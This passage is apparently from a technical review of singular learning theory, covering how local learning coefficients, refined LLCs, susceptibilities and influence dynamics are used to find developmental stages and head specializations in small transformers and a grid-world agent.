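Even without a theory of how SGD selects solutions, researchers can save copies of a network during training, estimate the LLC of each copy, and check whether the estimate changes when the network does. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They started from the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior stays concentrated on one solution for a while before jumping to another with a different $\lambda$. By analogy, they used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into developmental stages, then looked for matching changes in the network.

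### Finding the boundaries

The procedure is:

1. Estimate the LLC at each saved checkpoint, with the same sampler settings and the same random noise every time, so that chance accounts for less of the difference between checkpoints.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates.
3. Calculate the slope of this curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.
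4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or comes within a chosen tolerance of zero before moving away again.
5. Measure the network's behaviour and internal structure over the whole run, and see what changes in each stage.

The first four steps require no knowledge of what the network is learning, which is the method's main attraction. Researchers can also track a particular circuit through training with a score designed for it, but they must understand the circuit first.

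Once the settings are fixed, a program can mark the boundaries without human judgment, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether one uses the training step or its logarithm. The tolerance matters for only some boundaries. The slope has to pass through zero when the LLC stops rising and starts to fall. If the LLC only pauses during a longer rise or fall, the slope may never quite reach zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary can depend on the tolerance. In each of the two experiments, two of the four stage boundaries are pauses.

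The estimates are also expensive. Training the language model took about 6 GPU-hours, while estimating its LLC at all the checkpoints took about 200.

### A small language model

The first network was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP layers, and about 3.4 million parameters. Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads in the same kind of model, so there was a known circuit to look for. Training lasted 50,000 steps and used about 5 billion tokens of varied text, none of it repeated.

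| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

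For the first stage, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training text. These frequencies, called bigram statistics, give the best possible prediction from the current token alone. The model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

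After that, the model began to use more of the text. One sign of this is that setting the positional embedding (the learned vectors that represent where each token is in the sequence) to zero made almost no difference before step 900, but did increasing damage afterwards. During the second stage, the model also became much better at completing common words that its small vocabulary splits into several tokens, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on".

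The induction circuit formed in the order its mechanism would suggest. Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token during stages 3 and 4. During stage 4, two heads in the second layer began to match repeated tokens, and in-context learning improved on the measure Olsson and colleagues used. For example, the model completed the name "D/urs/ley" better once it had already appeared in a passage.

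The stage boundaries line up with changes that matter to someone studying circuits, but less closely than the table suggests. The heads that later made up the circuit began to read from each other's outputs near the start of stage 2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. The circuit therefore took most of three stages to form and doesn't correspond to any single one.

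Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the usual induction circuit. At step 900 it went through the same changes as the two-layer model: its predictions were closest to the bigram statistics, it started to use the positional embedding, and it began to learn longer sequences. There was an LLC boundary at that step too. But the one-layer model's estimated LLC had been falling since about step 400, while the two-layer model's had risen over the first stage as a whole. They did not look closely into this difference, which may be partly due to the different sampler settings used for the two models.

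### Learning linear regression from examples

The second network was a transformer with 51,717 parameters, including MLP layers. Each training sequence contained eight pairs $(x, y)$, with

$$y = t \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ and $t$ are vectors of four numbers. The vector $t$ stays the same within a sequence but changes from one sequence to the next. The network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it, so it cannot memorize $t$ and has to work it out from the examples in the sequence.

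| Stage | Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | Main changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts values near zero, ignoring earlier pairs |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; weights collapse in the final normalization layer |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
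| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Since $t$ averages zero, predicting zero is the best the network can do without looking at earlier pairs. Both transformers therefore began with the best prediction that ignores the context and later learned to use the context.

A stage can contain several changes. In-context learning appeared during the first half of stage 2. When the network first began to improve on early pairs, it temporarily got worse on later ones. The LLC curve has no boundary at either point.

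Stages 3 and 4 are more interesting for generalization, because the network changed considerably while the test loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps. As the LLC fell, the network got worse at sequences whose inputs $x$ were larger than those it usually saw in training, but it kept improving on sequences with an unusually large $t$. A lower LLC is therefore not a sign of general robustness. This doesn't contradict the $\lambda/n$ formula, which concerns new data from the training distribution.

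### Why the LLC falls

The weights that collapsed belong to layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. If an entry's weight and bias are both zero, the entry passes no information to the next layer, so the parameters there that only multiply that entry can take any value without affecting the output. Each of these parameters could contribute up to one half to $\lambda$ before the collapse and contributes nothing afterwards. A fall of 44.1 in $\lambda$ corresponds to about 88 directions each losing a full one half.

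Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They found similar collapses in the token and positional embeddings, and some attention heads settled on fixed positions regardless of the input. This happened without weight decay or other explicit regularization. But they note that the argument requires the weights to become exactly zero, which didn't happen, and that they may have missed other causes.

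For this network, the estimator used $n\beta = 66.7$ and $\gamma = 13.3$, which puts its cut-off at a curvature of about 0.2. If a collapse is incomplete, so that weights come close to zero without reaching it, the curvature in some directions can still fall below the cut-off. This lowers the estimate while the true $\lambda$ stays the same.

It is harder to explain why SGD moves this way. The network had a lower loss and a lower estimated LLC at the end of stage 4 than at the end of stage 2. The leading terms of the free energy formula make the later solution better at every sample size, so an ideal Bayesian learner should have preferred it from the start. The posterior would therefore never switch from one to the other, and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis does not cover the change. The same is true of stage 3 in the language model. The constant terms could delay a switch if the simpler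 solution occupies a small enough part of parameter space, but nobody has measured those terms for these networks. The saddle-point account of deep linear networks doesn't explain the change either, because it describes solutions that become steadily more complex.

Hoogland and colleagues write that a full theoretical account of these stages is still an open problem, and suggest that the differences between SGD and Bayesian inference may explain them. Because SGD moves in small steps, it might first find a complicated version of an algorithm and only later drift towards a simpler version that was always better.

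The LLC can also fall in settings other than regression. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. The model's LLC decreases as it learns more structured solutions, for instance when its attention heads specialize. New structure can thus appear while the LLC rises or falls, so the direction of the change alone is not enough to tell what is happening.

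### Curvature and repeated runs

Hoogland and colleagues checked whether the estimated LLC is just a compute-intensive measure of ordinary curvature. In the regression model, they tracked two standard summaries of the Hessian: its trace, which adds up the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalues, which give the curvature in the directions where it is greatest.

The Hessian measures rose with the LLC at the start of stage 2, but from about step 20,000 they fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell early in stage 3. Around step 120,000 the curvature began rising again, but the LLC kept falling through stage 4. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

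This is good evidence that the LLC estimate does not simply track the steepest curvature, but weaker evidence that higher-order degeneracy matters. At these settings, the estimate is close to half the number of ordinary quadratic directions with curvature well above 0.2. A few very steep directions dominate both the trace and the largest eigenvalues, so neither gives that number. Comparing the LLC with the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off would be more informative. If that number followed the LLC through all five stages, second derivatives would be enough to explain the curve.

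To see whether the stages recur, Hoogland and colleagues trained each network five times with different random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through the first four stages, and in three of them the fifth stage split further. All five regression models went through all five stages, with very little variation between runs.

Repeating the training run matters most for the small changes. The language model's fall of 1.57 is unlikely to be sampling error because the same stage appeared in five runs. With only one run, sampling error would have been a reasonable explanation. In the regression model, repeated estimates had an average standard deviation of about 4.2, larger than the final rise of 3.56 and about a third of the fall in stage 3. Differences within a run should be more reliable than this figure suggests because the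 same noise was reused at every checkpoint.

The repeated runs show that the LLC curve is reproducible. The method also depends on the interpretation of the stages, including which heads formed when, and that comes from only one run of each network.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions and learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with the regret $G$, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward the agent gets. For a region around a local minimum $w^*$ of the regret, they proved a formula of the same form as before:

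$$F_n \approx n\,G_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, or attempts at the task, and $G_n$ is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. If the minimum is local but not global, the formula needs an extra condition on the variance. The proof also assumes that the total reward in an episode never exceeds the best policy's average total reward from the same starting point. This holds, for example, if the environment responds deterministically to actions and the network can represent an optimal policy.

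The formula describes a generalized posterior, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between this posterior and SGD is unknown. They still used the formula to derive two predictions about SGD. They predicted that regret should stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly and, more specifically, that the LLC should rise during each drop.

The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns more for reaching the cheese in fewer moves. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly at every checkpoint.

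Elliott and colleagues identified three phases in the agent's training from its behaviour alone, by measuring how far its action probabilities were from those of each idealized policy. They then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase, for 25 agents with different random seeds.

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
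| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Both predictions held. Regret fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". This is a better test than the transformer experiments in one respect, because the LLC was not used to define the phases. Other researchers had already seen plateaus in reinforcement learning, so the rise in the LLC is the more informative result.

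The pattern depended on the task. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for the 25 agents because those settings produced the largest share of runs with two transitions. When they reduced the penalty for taking longer, some agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. Over the settings they tried, a linear formula based on how often the cheese could be anywhere and how strongly the reward favoured speed matched the time of the move from phase 1 to phase 2 to within about 9%. But they fitted the formula to the completed runs, and it does not involve the LLC.

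In every run, the LLC also fell gradually in the second half of phase 3, although the agent's behaviour and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD moving towards a simpler representation of the same policy. The fall resembles the later stages of the regression model and raises the same theoretical problem.

The second phase illustrates why these transitions might matter for AI safety. If training stopped there, the agent would head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designer did not intend. According to Elliott and colleagues, a simpler policy of this kind can persist because, with limited data, its low $\lambda$ outweighs its higher regret. This describes how the generalized posterior would behave, but the experiment doesn't settle whether SGD stays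 at that policy for the same reason.

### Does a change in the LLC mean a transition?

In 2026 an independent researcher tested the LLC on a version of the toy autoencoder in which each input feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity. The researcher focused on a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of dimensions the network uses, from about 1.81 to 2.00.

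In 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. The individual features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, but the measurable effect on the LLC came with the later jump.

The researcher then varied the sparsity. At 0.3, the network stores just two features, one for each dimension, and no jump takes place. The LLC curve still drifted about three times as far as at the usual sparsity of 0.7, which suggests that changes in the LLC are not a reliable sign of transitions.

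Part of that difference may be unrelated to structure. At a sparsity of 0.3, each feature is active 70% of the time instead of 30%, so the loss should be roughly twice as steep in directions that affect the features, and steeper directions can add more to the estimate. The network also learns two features, which should raise the LLC even without a jump. And Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus rather than total drift. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every rise in the LLC means a circuit has formed. The seed test is also a reason not to draw conclusions from one run, although the five transformer runs agreed much better than the 20 toy runs did.

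### Explaining transitions afterwards

Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and say that the stages roughly coincide with changes in structure and behaviour. They expect only large changes to show up as separate stages, and they leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

Another problem, raised in a survey by Barez and colleagues, is that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions after training and match them to events they already know about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

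Matching stage boundaries to changes in scores after the fact leaves many possible matches to choose from. The language model's developers knew from Olsson and colleagues that induction heads would probably form, and they tracked many scores, some of which changed over thousands of steps. With enough scores, at least one will change near almost any boundary. One could check for this by placing four boundaries at random many times and counting how often the same scores match them as well as they match the original four.

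A boundary also does not show which components are responsible for it, because the LLC here is measured for the whole network, though later work measures it for individual heads. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and the abrupt improvement came only from their combined effects. In such a case, it would be a mistake to look for one component that changed suddenly.

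The theory has produced some predictions that researchers could test on new runs. One is the rise of the LLC in the mouse experiment. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* derives another, that the influence of individual training examples on a model's predictions should rise and fall during training, with peaks at the transitions. The paper then tests this in networks trained by SGD. Both predictions concern what happens during a transition, not when one will occur.

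Putting the measured values into the free energy formula gives a transition time that is far too early. Between the end of stage 3 and the end of stage 4, the language model's loss fell by 0.40 and its estimated LLC rose by 8.62. If we ignore the lower-order terms, the posterior should switch when $n/\log n$ equals $8.62/0.40$, which happens at about 100 sequences of text. The model had already seen 850,000 sequences when stage 4 began. For the switch to come at that point, the LLC would have to rise by about 25,000.

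That is possible for a network with 3.4 million parameters, whose $\lambda$ could be as high as 1.7 million. The estimates came from chains with a cut-off of about 4.6, which would leave out most of the flatter directions, so the true change in $\lambda$ may be much larger than 8.62. Or the formula may not describe when SGD makes the change. We cannot use the estimates to choose between these explanations, because their absolute size is too uncertain to date a transition, although they are useful for comparing checkpoints.

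## Measuring single components and their response to data

The LLC of a whole network can show that something changed during training, but not which heads changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore measured refined LLCs in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. A refined LLC is restricted to the weights of one component, uses the loss on a chosen dataset, or both. They studied the same two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages.

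### The refined LLC

Split the parameters into $v$, the weights of the component, and $u$, all the others. Hold $u$ at its trained value $u^*$ and let only $v$ vary. If $L'$ is the population loss on the chosen data, the low-loss region is the set of $v$ near the trained value $v^*$ for which

$$L'(u^*, v) - L'(u^*, v^*) < \epsilon$$

The refined LLC is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues run the usual SGLD chains, but update only the component's weights and draw the batches from the chosen data.

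The refined LLCs of the parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole. In the model $y = (u+v)x$, each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is held fixed, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, because changes in the two weights can cancel only when both are free to vary. In the network $y = w_2w_1x$ with a target of zero, each weight has a coefficient of 0 at the origin, because the output stays zero whatever its value while the other weight is fixed at zero, but the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. A refined LLC therefore describes a component given the rest of the network, and it can change when another layer changes.

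Changing the data brings back the problem of checkpoints that are not minima. Parameters trained on general text will not necessarily be at a minimum of the loss on code, even at the end of the run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of any single estimate in a transformer, and rely instead on the estimates ranking the heads correctly.

### How the heads separated

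Wang and colleagues classified the heads independently of the curves so that they could compare the curves with what the heads do. They identified the previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns. For each head, they also replaced its output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked which kind of pattern each token completed.

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer | Behaviour at the end of training |
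|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | Attends to the token before |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | Attends to the current token; its purpose is unclear |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | Continues a repeated sequence |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | Predicts common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps |

Some multigram heads specialize in brackets and similar pairs, such as quotation marks or "neither" and "nor".

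The heads' refined LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged, and heads of the same type tended to have curves of the same shape. Wang and colleagues ran four clustering algorithms on the curves without the type labels. In the second layer, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads, and with four groups the two bracket specialists formed a pair. The groups matched the head types less closely in the first layer, where one multigram head either joined the previous-token and current-token heads or formed a group by itself.

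The standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves in each layer, so Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye. Three more training runs with different random seeds provide better evidence for the grouping. The groups from the first run mostly matched the right heads in the other runs, with a few mistakes about previous-token and current-token heads. In some of these runs, however, the LLC of the whole network never fell in the way that defines stage 3, which qualifies the earlier finding that the stages recur.

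In the second layer, the heads with the highest refined LLCs had memorized the most multigrams, while the induction and bracket heads had lower values. We would expect this if the refined LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head, since a rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. However, the correlation is across only a handful of heads in one network.

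Ablation gave much of the same information with less compute. When Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different input, the resulting increases in loss put the heads in almost the same order as their final refined LLCs. The curves over training were more distinctive for some heads, including one of the induction heads, and less distinctive for another. For most heads, it is hard to say what the refined LLC adds to ablation.

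Wang and colleagues also tried to count the large eigenvalues of the whole network's Hessian, which would help show whether second derivatives are enough to explain the LLC curve. The count barely changed during training and depended heavily on the method, so they regard the result as inconclusive. The fixed-threshold version counted only eigenvalues above 500, while the LLC estimates had a cut-off of about 6.7, so the count left out directions between these values that the estimates include.

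### What each head specializes in

Computer code repeats variable names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have higher refined LLCs on code than on general text, and the multigram heads to have lower ones. They found both differences.

The two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text at the end of training, but head 1:6 had a much higher value than head 1:7 on code. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) This suggested that 1:6 had specialized in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these included more punctuation and special characters. This supports the interpretation, although they judged the difference from examples instead of counting.

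On code, the curve for head 1:7 rose and peaked several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6. If the peaks mark when each head forms, then after one head is removed, the remaining in-context learning should come from the other head and appear at the time of that head's peak. Ablating each head at many checkpoints, a more rigorous test of the timing, showed this in both cases.

### The multigram circuit

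Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described in this model. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only fairly simple multigrams, and used its predictions instead of real text as the target. A head's refined LLC on this target should reflect how much information the head holds about simple multigrams.

Early in training, these curves resembled the ones for real text. They diverged from around stage 3, when the values for the first layer's multigram heads began to fall. The fall was surprising because ablation showed that those heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues proposed that the first-layer heads had stopped predicting some simple multigrams and started passing information to the second-layer heads, which could then predict more complicated ones.

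They checked this in three ways:

- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training it mainly affected brackets and other paired symbols. The prediction of "ago" in phrases like "years ago" had moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer head.
- **Path patching.** Head 1:5 specializes in closing brackets. Wang and colleagues recorded its output with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, then inserted that output into an otherwise normal run, so that only 1:5 was deprived of their contribution. On artificial sentences with nested brackets, this increased the loss from about the time they expected. With unnested brackets the effect was small by the end of training.
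- **Composition scores.** These are calculated from the weights and measure how strongly a later head's keys can draw on an earlier head's output. The scores between the multigram heads of the two layers rose together during stage 4.

Path patching gives good evidence that head 1:5 uses the first-layer heads for nested brackets. The larger claim, that the multigram heads of both layers form one circuit, depends mostly on the composition scores, which show that a head could use another's output but not that it does. The explanation of why the first-layer values fell is an interpretation of the curves, though it is consistent with the examples of multigrams moving between layers.

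### Susceptibilities

Estimating a refined LLC requires a separate set of sampling chains for each dataset and gives one number for the whole dataset. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which can be calculated for individual tokens without sampling again on new data. The idea comes from physics, where a material's susceptibility describes how its magnetization responds to a weak magnetic field. Here a small change in the data takes the place of the field.

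For a component $C$, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the amount by which the loss rises when only the weights of $C$ move from their trained values. Multiplied by $n\beta$, its average over the posterior for those weights is the estimated refined LLC. Now mix a small proportion $h$ of new data into the original distribution. If $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on the new data, the loss on the mixture is

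$$L_h(w) = (1-h)L(w) + hL'(w)$$

The posterior shifts, and so does the average of $\phi_C$, which becomes

$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi_C(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L_h(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw}$$

The susceptibility $\chi$ is the rate at which this average changes with $h$, starting from $h = 0$ and divided by $n\beta$. To calculate it, write $\Delta L = L' - L$, which is the derivative of $L_h$ with respect to $h$. Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$, and differentiating the denominator gives a similar term with the opposite sign. Together,

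$$\chi = -\left(\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi_C\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\right) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

The averages on the right use the original posterior, so one can sample around the trained network once, record the losses on any new data along the way, and estimate how the component would respond to that data.

The new data can be a single token $y$ in a context $x$. Then $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss. A negative susceptibility means changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by more than average. Baker and colleagues say the head "expresses" the token in this case, and "suppresses" it if the susceptibility is positive. They apply these terms after subtracting each head's average, so the terms describe one token relative to others.

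Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but the connection is loose. Take a component with one weight, whose loss has curvature $a$ on the original data and $b$ on the new data, and ignore the Gaussian term that keeps the chain local. The susceptibility is

$$\chi = -\frac{b-a}{2a\,(n\beta)^2}$$

The susceptibility is negative if the new loss is steeper than the old one, but the refined LLC is 1/2 on both datasets, so its rate of change is zero. The two differ because $\phi_C$ still uses the original loss after the data shift. A susceptibility can therefore reflect ordinary curvature, with no change in degeneracy.

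### Finding the induction circuit in the responses

Baker and colleagues applied this to the same two-layer model. Their procedure, which they call structural inference, has four steps:

1. Sample 20,000 tokens, with their contexts, from each of several kinds of text, such as legal opinions, code and emails.
2. Estimate the susceptibility of every head to every token. Arrange the results in a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head, and treat the two layers separately.
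3. Rescale each column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that heads with large responses do not dominate.
4. Find the principal components of the matrix. The first is the weighted combination of heads that varies most across tokens, the second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

Each component links a group of heads to the kinds of token on which they respond most strongly.

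| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike | Word endings, repeated patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads | Repeated patterns against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Includes the bracket heads | Closing brackets, among others |

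The main result is that the second component gave weights of one sign to all five heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the induction circuit, and weights of the opposite sign to the other eleven. The five are the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head. Random signs would divide a layer correctly less than 1% of the time, and Baker and colleagues found the same division in four separately trained models. They interpret the division as the circuit expressing repeated patterns while the other heads suppress them.

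The third component is less convincing because it includes two heads besides the three that ablation had linked to brackets, and because its tokens differ between the layers.

It is striking that the induction circuit appears in a component with only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer. Baker and colleagues interpret the dominant first component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. There may be a simpler explanation in the way they estimate the covariance, which combines two kinds of chain:

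$$\hat\chi = -\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle_C + \langle\phi_C\rangle_C\,\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}$$

In the averages marked $C$, only the component's weights vary, while in the one marked "all" every weight varies. The last factor is the same for every head. It measures how much more than average a token's loss rises when the whole network is disturbed, and if it is large, it will make all the columns look alike. Tokens that the network predicts confidently, such as the ends of words, should have high values because a disturbance can raise their loss the most. The starts of words are harder to predict and should have low values. The first component shows this pattern.

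Baker and colleagues tested these components by comparing them with labels that Wang and colleagues had obtained earlier, partly through ablation. They did not ablate heads themselves. The comparison gives independent support for the recovery of the induction circuit. The idea that the other heads suppress repeated patterns lacks this support because it rests on the signs of the susceptibilities.

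The researchers compared susceptibilities with ablation token by token, for two heads and two datasets, and found almost no correlation. The susceptibilities also did not match the heads' direct effects on the output probabilities. The researchers take the lack of correlation with ablation as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But if a head helps to predict a token in the ordinary sense, removing it should usually make the prediction worse, unless other heads compensate. Neither head was part of the second layer's induction pair, and the first component may have hidden any relationship. Repeating the comparison for the induction heads, with that component removed, would be a fairer test of whether "expression" means what it appears to mean.

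### Clusters of responses

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters in *Towards Spectroscopy*. Most of their results are for the smallest model, for which they calculated the responses to 780,000 tokens in context. Each token has a vector of susceptibilities, one for each head, and the network should handle tokens with similar vectors in similar ways.

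Their theory explains why such tokens should form clusters. Imagine a table of the probability of every next token $y$ after every context $x$. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, each pairing a set of contexts with a set of continuations, which they call modes. The susceptibility vector of a token is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

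where $\alpha$ runs over the context patterns and $\beta$ over the continuation patterns. The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depends only on the data and measures how strongly the pair of patterns applies to this token. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of $s$, so their susceptibility vectors are close. If the network has no response to the pattern that distinguishes them, their vectors can also be close.

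Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, so Gordon and colleagues looked for the clusters directly. They subtracted the average from each vector, which removes the response common to all heads, and connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. A good cluster $S$ in this graph has a low conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{\text{total weight of edges leaving } S}{\text{total weight of edge ends in } S}$$

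For very large sets, the denominator uses the tokens outside $S$ instead. They started from a random token, ranked the others by how often a random walk from it would reach them, and cut the list where the conductance was lowest. They then removed the tokens above the cut and started again.

This produced 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same symbol. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters, as do the opening brackets in $f(x)$ and "(a)". Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

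Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature, although the features came from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When the researchers recalculated the susceptibilities in larger models, the original clusters still held together, with conductance well below 1 in every model up to 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. They found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they searched the larger models from scratch, and they suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances noisier as models grow.

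The responses contain a lot of recognizable structure, but these results do not show that each cluster has its own mechanism. Gordon and colleagues suggest this when they say that the two uses of the asterisk indicate distinct computations, but the evidence is that the clusters are coherent and agree with another unsupervised method. An ablation could test the claim by removing the heads that respond most strongly to one cluster and checking whether the loss rises more on its tokens than on those in the other. The settings also put the sampler's cut-off at a curvature of 100 for the smallest model, so the responses mostly reflect steep directions in the loss, far from the limit in which $\lambda$ is defined.

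Gordon and colleagues suggest running the relationship backwards, to choose training data that would produce a desired change in the network.

### Influence that changes during training

The same covariance can describe how one training example affects another. Replace $\phi_C$ with the loss $\ell_j$ on example $j$. The response to giving example $i$ slightly more weight is then

$$I_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

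A negative value means that more weight on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$. Standard methods calculate influence once, at the end of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* argues that this misses changes in influence from one stage to the next.

Suppose the posterior is split between solutions A and B, with probabilities $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, and let $\mu_{i,A}$ be the average loss on example $i$ in solution A. The covariance has one part from variation within each solution and another from the difference between them:

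$$\pi_A\pi_B\,(\mu_{i,A} - \mu_{i,B})(\mu_{j,A} - \mu_{j,B})$$

If both examples have a loss 1 lower in B, this term is 0.25 when the posterior is evenly split between the two solutions and about 0.01 when 99% of it is in one. Influence can therefore peak at a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, and it can also change sign. The chains used in practice stay near one checkpoint, so they will miss this term unless they can reach both solutions from there.

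The paper first tests the predictions in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of various animals and plants. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes it worse at "sparrow". Retraining experiments confirm that the timing matters. Retraining without "dog" gives a similar pattern, and removing "dog" for only 100 passes through the data affects another example most when the removal is near the time of peak influence. The peaks also follow from the equations for gradient descent in this network, so they aren't evidence that a posterior governs the process.

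The researchers trained a 3-million-parameter transformer repeatedly from the same starting parameters and with the same data order. In each run, they multiplied the loss on repeated patterns by four during a different 500-step window. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. A window starting at step 2,000 made little difference to when the heads formed, while later windows made them form as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000. The windows that sped up formation came when the influence between repeated tokens was rapidly becoming more negative in the unmodified run.

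This experiment intervened on the data, so it gives better evidence of cause than matching two curves. But it used only one run per window and did not compare influence with a simpler way to time the intervention. In a separate run of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the ordinary induction score began to rise just before the influence did, so the score alone might have identified much the same windows.

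## When two algorithms fit the same training data

Changing the data can change when a circuit forms, but it is harder to predict which of two solutions a network will learn when both fit the training data. Researchers have tried to predict this using singular learning theory in three settings: transformers that learn a general method and later abandon it, networks that memorize first and generalize much later, and classifiers that can learn either of two rules for matching parentheses.

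### A general solution that doesn't last

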